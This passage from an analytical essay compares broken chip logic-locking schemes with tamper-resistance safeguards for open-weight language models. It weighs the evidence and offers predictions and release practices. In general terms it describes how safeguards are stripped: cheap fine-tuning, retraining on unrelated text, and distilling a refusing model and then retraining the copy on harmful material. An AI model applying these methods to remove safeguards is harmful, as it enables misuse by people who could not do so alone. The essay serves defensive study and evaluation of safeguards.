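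Their strictest game seems too demanding. The attacker sees two models trained on the same data and a protected version of one of them, and must say which one was protected. A protected model must give nearly the same answers as its original, so if the two originals answer some question differently enough, the attacker can find the match by asking all three that question. Beerel and colleagues avoided this problem in their game for locked circuits by not giving the attacker a working chip.

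### Using and copying a hidden model

Even perfect obfuscation hides only how a model computes its answers. By definition, the obfuscated model gives the same answers as the original, so if the original would answer a dangerous question, the obfuscated model will too.

iO would protect suppressed knowledge in one ideal case. Suppose a model refuses every dangerous request, however the user words it, and another circuit of the same size behaves identically on every possible prompt without containing the dangerous knowledge. The obfuscated versions would be indistinguishable, so an attacker could not reliably extract the knowledge from the first, because doing so would distinguish it from the second. But existing models give dangerous answers to some carefully worded requests, and an obfuscator has to preserve those answers. An obfuscated model, like one sealed in an enclave, would also no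 longer count as open-weight.

An attacker can also distil the model, which means training a second one to imitate its answers. Yang and colleagues had to allow for this when defining a game that tests whether an attacker can get the protected model's answers with less computation than running it takes. They limit the attacker's total computation to less than a single run, because an attacker with more could distil a faster copy.

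Cheng and colleagues estimate how many answers are enough. If D measures the complexity of the family of models to which the original belongs, an attacker with

N ≥ c·(D + log(1/δ))/ε²

answers to randomly chosen questions can find a copy with an average error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The constant c does not depend on the model. Halving the permitted error requires four times as many answers. The result assumes that the attacker can find the model in that family which best fits the answers, which may take enormous computing power. It also does not show that fewer answers are safe.

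Small experiments are consistent with this. *Preventing Distillation-based Attacks on Neural Network IP* hid the weights of one layer at a time with a scheme based on logic locking, and found that an attacker's accuracy rose with the number of queries, at a rate that depended on the layer.

An attacker could train a new model on the answers of one that always refuses harmful requests. The copy would have similar general ability but no tamper resistance. It would not gain the knowledge behind the refusals, but the attacker could then retrain it on harmful material. A certificate for the original would not apply to the copy unless the certificate covered this kind of copying, called distillation.

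## The argument from chips to model weights, premise by premise

The case for expecting model safeguards to fail as chip locks did has four premises.

1. The attacker holds the whole artefact, and the defender cannot change it after release.
2. The blocked function is still inside the artefact.
3. The designers showed only that it resists named attacks.
4. Researchers broke the chip locks that had these three features, usually soon after publication.

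If the first three premises also describe a safeguard for open weights, the fourth gives a reason to expect that it will be broken too. TAR fits the description well because anyone can download a model it protects, retraining on unrelated text restored the blocked knowledge, and its inventors tested it against a list of fine-tuning attacks. But this is an argument from past cases, so even true premises make the conclusion only likely. How likely depends on how many locks survived and how a language model differs from a chip.

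### From EPIC to SCONE

Some designers tried to defeat the SAT attack with circuit features that it did not model. Cyclic locking adds loops of wires. Azar and colleagues explain that these loops can make the attack run forever or stop at a wrong key. The CycSAT attack works out in advance which keys would close a loop and excludes them from the solver's search. To counter this, SRCLock makes the number of loops grow so fast that this preparation would take too long. In delay locking, a wrong key makes signals arrive too early or too late, and an ordinary SAT formula does not represent time. The TimingSAT attack added timing analysis. The SMT attack, which combines a SAT solver with solvers for timing, graphs and arithmetic, broke both SRCLock and delay locking.

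LoPher placed the protected logic inside the rounds of a block cipher, which encrypts data in fixed-size blocks. Basu Roy, Knechtel and colleagues (2024) reported the first successful attack on it. They found that many of LoPher's keys were equivalent, which made the search much smaller. They recovered the locked test circuits from a few thousand measurements of power consumption. SCONE's designers, Han, Xing and colleagues (2025), reported that it resisted five attacks based on a chip's structure or on its inputs and outputs.

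| Lock | Published | Claim | First break | Interval in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 2008 | Too many keys to try | 2012, by reading key bits one at a time | 4 |
| Interfering key gates | 2012 | No input exposes a single key bit | 2015, SAT attack | 3 |
| SARLock | 2016 | The SAT attack needs about 2^n queries | 2017, bypass attack | 1 |
| Anti-SAT | 2016 | The SAT attack needs about 2^n queries | 2016, removal attack | Under 1 |
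| Cyclic locking | 2017 | Loops defeat the SAT attack | 2017, CycSAT | Under 1 |
| Delay locking | 2017 | SAT formulas do not represent timing | 2018, TimingSAT | 1 |
| SFLL-HD | 2017 | Provable security against SAT and removal attacks | 2018, FALL | 1 |
| SRCLock | 2018 | Too many loops for CycSAT | 2019, SMT attack | 1 |
| Full-Lock | 2019 | Each solver run takes too long | 2020, by rewriting the formula | 1 |
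| CAS-Lock | 2020 | Many queries and frequent errors | By 2021, all-zero key | 1 or less |
| LoPher | 2020 | Security from a block cipher | 2024, power measurements | 4 |
| SCONE | June 2025 | Resists five known attacks | July 2026, by recovering the encoding | 1 |

Most of the intervals are differences between calendar years, so a "1" can be anywhere from a few months to nearly two years. By this count, nine of the ten locks published after the SAT attack were broken within about a year. The SCONE entry is the weakest, because the attack on it removed what SCONE had added without finding the locking key.

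A table in the survey by Azar and colleagues shows how 15 attacks performed against ten locks. No attack fully broke more than six of the locks, but every lock fell to at least one attack. SFLL withstood all of them except FALL. Withstanding many attacks was therefore poor evidence that a lock would withstand the next one, which is a reason for caution about TAR's results against 26 attacks.

The twelve failures are not independent, however. SARLock, Anti-SAT, SFLL and CAS-Lock belong to one family of designs, and Srivastava helped design Anti-SAT, delay locking and SCONE. The failures are therefore weaker evidence about a new kind of safeguard than twelve failures of unrelated designs would be.

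### Locks with no published break

A list of broken locks cannot show how often locks break, because it leaves out the unbroken ones. In 2022, Beerel and colleagues published a fairer list of ten schemes that appeared after the SAT attack. Five of them had no published attack, which suggests much better odds for the designer.

But all five broken schemes date from 2017 and 2018, and all five unbroken ones date from 2019 to 2021. We would expect this pattern if most locks fail after a delay and the newer ones had not been around long enough to be broken. Beerel and colleagues warn that a scheme with no known attack may still be broken later.

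Attackers also focused much more on some designs than on others. Zhong and Guin sort 48 papers on locks into seven families and list the attacks on each family. They cite 15 papers attacking the family that includes SARLock and SFLL, and two to six attacking each of the others.

Attacking an obscure lock takes a lot of preparation. *LockForge* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that in most recent years fewer than 10% of the leading papers on logic locking came with public code, so an attacker usually has to rebuild the lock from its description. Even locks that were tested may have been tested only briefly. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) found that researchers had stopped their attacks after anywhere from seconds to days.

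*Hide & Seek* provides the best evidence on whether logic-locking schemes went unbroken because they were secure. Its attacks recovered keys from nine previously unbroken schemes, so at least those nine had lasted because attackers had neglected them.

Universal circuits are an exception. Their proof leaves nothing in the netlist for an attacker to find, although it assumes that nobody probes the finished chip. In *PSYLOCKE*, Watanabe, Asano and colleagues (2025) present a lock with lower overhead that reveals how the circuit's gates are connected and has a security proof for the rest. They report that its combined measure of area, power and delay is about a tenth that of an earlier provably secure scheme. PSYLOCKE dates from May 2025, so the absence of a known break is still weak evidence of its security, and the proof is better evidence.

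Universal circuits are an exception because they satisfy the first premise but not the second. The attacker has the whole netlist, but the secret function is not in it.

### Copies that nobody can recall

The first premise is at least as true of models as of chips. A foundry has the netlist, but it needs special equipment to read a key from a finished chip and a factory to use what it steals. Someone who downloads a model has all its weights and can copy a modified version for free, so one person who disables the safeguards can share the result with many others who could not have done it themselves. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

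The premise does not apply if a developer keeps part of the model on a server. Casper and colleagues do not count this as an open-weight release, and they note that attackers can easily reconstruct a small private portion of a model. Researchers do not yet understand how the effort required grows with the size of the model and of the hidden part.

### No key and no unlocked copy

Most model safeguards withhold an ability from everybody, so they have no key for the SAT attack to find. But many chip attackers didn't use the key either. They cut out the lock or corrected the errors it introduced. Fine-tuning that restores a blocked ability resembles those attacks, because it produces a working copy without revealing a secret.

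The lack of a key may even help the attacker. A key lets the chip designer withhold information from the foundry, and the proof for universal circuits depends on this. If a safeguard consists entirely of published weights, the attacker receives every part of it.

A better objection is that someone attacking a model may have no oracle. A chip attacker can buy an unlocked copy that gives the correct output for any input, but a developer need not release an unprotected version of its model. Other models, textbooks and research papers can stand in for the oracle, but another model may be wrong, and a text covers only the questions its author considered. The attacker may also struggle to check the result. Testing whether a program runs is easy, but a non-expert may be unable to tell a correct answer in biology from a plausible mistake.

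An attacker can, however, tolerate more errors in a language model than in a chip. A pirated processor that fails on 1% of inputs is useless, so AppSAT's approximate keys were a limited threat to some chips. Every existing language model answers more than 1% of questions wrongly, and people still find them useful. The attacker therefore only has to recover a version of the blocked ability that works well enough.

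### The price of relearning

A chip attacker who finds the key gets the whole function back at once. A model attacker may have to retrain the model, which takes computing power and suitable data. This gives the defence an advantage, but the two requirements differ greatly in size.

Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The cost would be higher for the largest models, but tens of dollars is far below the thousands that Rahman's team estimated for reading a key out of a chip with rented equipment. Data could be a much greater obstacle than cost if the material is rare or takes an expert to assemble. But if a safeguard has only suppressed the knowledge, unrelated text may be enough to bring it back.

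The third premise holds for every safeguard tested so far, because none has a proof that covers all the attacks that need few resources. Casper and colleagues note that defenders often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred training steps. The gap is smaller than it sounds because each step uses a batch of examples. With 32 in a batch, 300 steps would cover 9,600 examples. Stronger evidence comes from outside teams that tried other training configurations on the same safeguard.

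### What filtering changes

Data filtering challenges the second premise, because a model that never learned a subject has no knowledge of it to unlock. The *Deep Ignorance* models withstood more retraining than models with safeguards added later.

A universal circuit also omits something, a program that only the designer knows and nobody can work out from the rest of the chip, whereas a filtered model lacks knowledge that is available in libraries and partly follows from what the model was allowed to learn. An attacker therefore has to retrain the filtered model to gain the ability rather than unlock it, so the strength of filtering depends on how hard the data is to obtain. The argument from chip locks is much weaker for filtered models, but it gives no reason to think relearning will be hard.

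### The precedent of block ciphers

Someone could accept the history of logic locking but object that block ciphers are a better comparison. Designers of block ciphers also publish a scheme, wait for others to break it and repair it. Beerel and colleagues point out that AES, the most widely used block cipher, has no security proof either, yet such ciphers have withstood decades of attack. On this view, broken safeguards are a normal stage in the development of good ones.

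Beerel and colleagues think definitions explain the difference. Cryptographers agree on what a secure cipher must achieve, so designers know what to aim for and attackers know what counts as a break, but logic locking had no such agreement. Masserova and colleagues likewise blame informal notions of security for the field's "cycle of attacks and ad hoc defenses".

Tamper-resistance research is closer to logic locking in this respect. TAR ranked very differently on two benchmarks, partly because they used different rules for whether a ruined model counts as a success. Casper and colleagues write that no testing framework yet covers the full range of tampering methods.

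A shared definition would help, but ciphers also have a secret key, and a safeguard built into public weights usually has nothing left to keep secret. Saha and colleagues invoke Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. AES can meet this standard because an attacker who knows every detail of its published design still lacks the key.

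Adding a cipher to a lock does not automatically make the lock as strong as the cipher. Aksoy and colleagues conclude from their own tests that locks without cryptographic components are already broken or will be. But LoPher contained a cipher, and attackers found a weakness in how the cipher was used. Karn and colleagues note that LoPher hid fewer than ten gates in total in its experiments, yet significantly increased area and power use and reduced speed.

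The precedent does suggest a better way to test safeguards. The US standards agency adopted AES in 2001 after a public competition in which cryptographers spent years attacking the candidates. AI researchers could hold a similar contest with models whose blocked subject is harmless, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine. A break would then harm no one. A method that survived on a small model might still fail on a much larger one, a problem AES did not have.

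### AI and the time to the first break

If many locks went unbroken because few people tried to break them, AI could remove that protection by doing the tedious part of an attack. *LockForge*, an early example, used language models to write working code from the descriptions of ten locking schemes, most of which had no public code. It also checked that each locked circuit matched the original with the right key and produced wrong outputs with other keys.

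All ten programs that GPT-5 wrote passed these tests, with at most minor problems, but only two of DeepSeek-V3's did. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no fully correct program within ten rounds of revision. These models date from 2025, and those of late 2026 are much better at programming. Saha and colleagues, several of whom were also on the *LockForge* team, cite that paper for the locked circuits on which they tested their SCONE attack.

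That attack still appeared 13 months after SCONE, no faster than the breaks of a decade earlier. One case is not enough to establish a trend in either direction.

AI should be good at breaking logic locking, because a computer can check whether a recovered circuit is correct. The success of an attack on a model's safeguards is harder to judge, but benchmarks already score these attacks automatically, and much of the attacker's work is trying many configurations and keeping the best result.

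Defenders can run the same search before they publish, which would weed out weak designs that now survive for a year. But the first premise leaves them at a disadvantage, because a developer can use only the AI available before release, while attackers can attack the same weights again with every better model that comes out afterwards.

### Five predictions

The argument is more useful if it says what should happen next. Each of these predictions could turn out to be false.

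1. A safeguard that withstands its designers' attacks will fail against one they left out. This has already been seen with TAR, representation noising and SEAM. A safeguard that outside teams had attacked freely for several years without success would be strong evidence against it.
2. Adding one safeguard to another will give little protection against an attacker who can deal with them separately, as happened with two-layer chip locks. This is disputed. Filtering and circuit breaking resisted more kinds of attack together than apart, but a combined attack still defeated them.
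3. Models that never learned an ability will resist tampering for longer than models that only suppress it. This is disputed as well. Most direct comparisons favour filtering, but Rosati's team greatly narrowed the gap by rewriting a filtered model's weights, at least in short runs.
4. Someone will recover an ability from a model with rearranged weights without having the key. This is untested for skills such as a language, because the designers reported a retraining test only for invented biographies.
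5. For locks and safeguards published from 2026 onwards, the usual time to the first break will fall well below a year. This is untested. If most of those published in 2027 were still standing in 2029 despite serious attempts to break them, the prediction would be wrong.

The third prediction matters most to a developer choosing a safeguard today.

### Releasing a model as if its safeguards had failed

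A developer can decide whether to publish without settling any of this. It can assume that someone will remove the safeguards, remove them itself first, and measure what the model can then do. If the stripped model can do little more than models people can already download, the release does not depend on the safeguards. If it can do much more, the developer would be relying on a kind of protection with a poor record.

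OpenAI did this with gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025, fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It reported that the fine-tuned model performed worse than its own closed model o3, which it had rated below its high-risk threshold in both areas. Compared with other open models, the fine-tuned model was perhaps slightly more capable in biology but did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI said these findings contributed to its decision to release the model.

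The test avoids the question of how long a safeguard lasts, but it shows only what one team achieved with the methods of the time, and later attackers may do better with the same weights. Casper and colleagues note that simple changes after release can raise a model's abilities well above the advertised level, and that researchers understand this poorly for open models. Because the test compares each release with existing open models, every developer can truthfully say that its release adds only a little, even as the abilities available to everyone keep growing.

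Few developers report anything similar. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025, one from each of ten organisations. The documentation for six mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Only gpt-oss came with a tampering test, and none of the documentation mentioned training for tamper resistance or a staged release. Developers may have taken these steps without documenting them, but outsiders cannot tell.

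Their paper lists 16 open problems, ten of which concern training data, tamper-resistant training and tampering tests. One is which attacks a worst-case test needs to include, since trying every combination is too expensive and nobody knows which ones are redundant. Another is whether developers can build in enough resistance to hinder misuse at all, given how little a fine-tuning run costs.

Three of the problems concern staged release, in which a developer first gives limited access and watches for unexpected uses. Splitting the model between the user's machine and a server slows it down, because the two must exchange data for every piece of text the model produces. Existing systems for computing on encrypted data can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, a tiny fraction of a leading model's size.

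The last three are about tracing models after release. Watermarks, hidden signals that identify a model or its output, can become undetectable after ordinary fine-tuning or compression. With current methods, working out which models on a large hosting site descend from which would take millions of comparisons. Researchers have also proposed cryptographic proofs of how a model was trained, which would let outsiders check claims such as a developer's statement that it filtered out certain data. Producing such a proof for a large training run still takes far too much computation.
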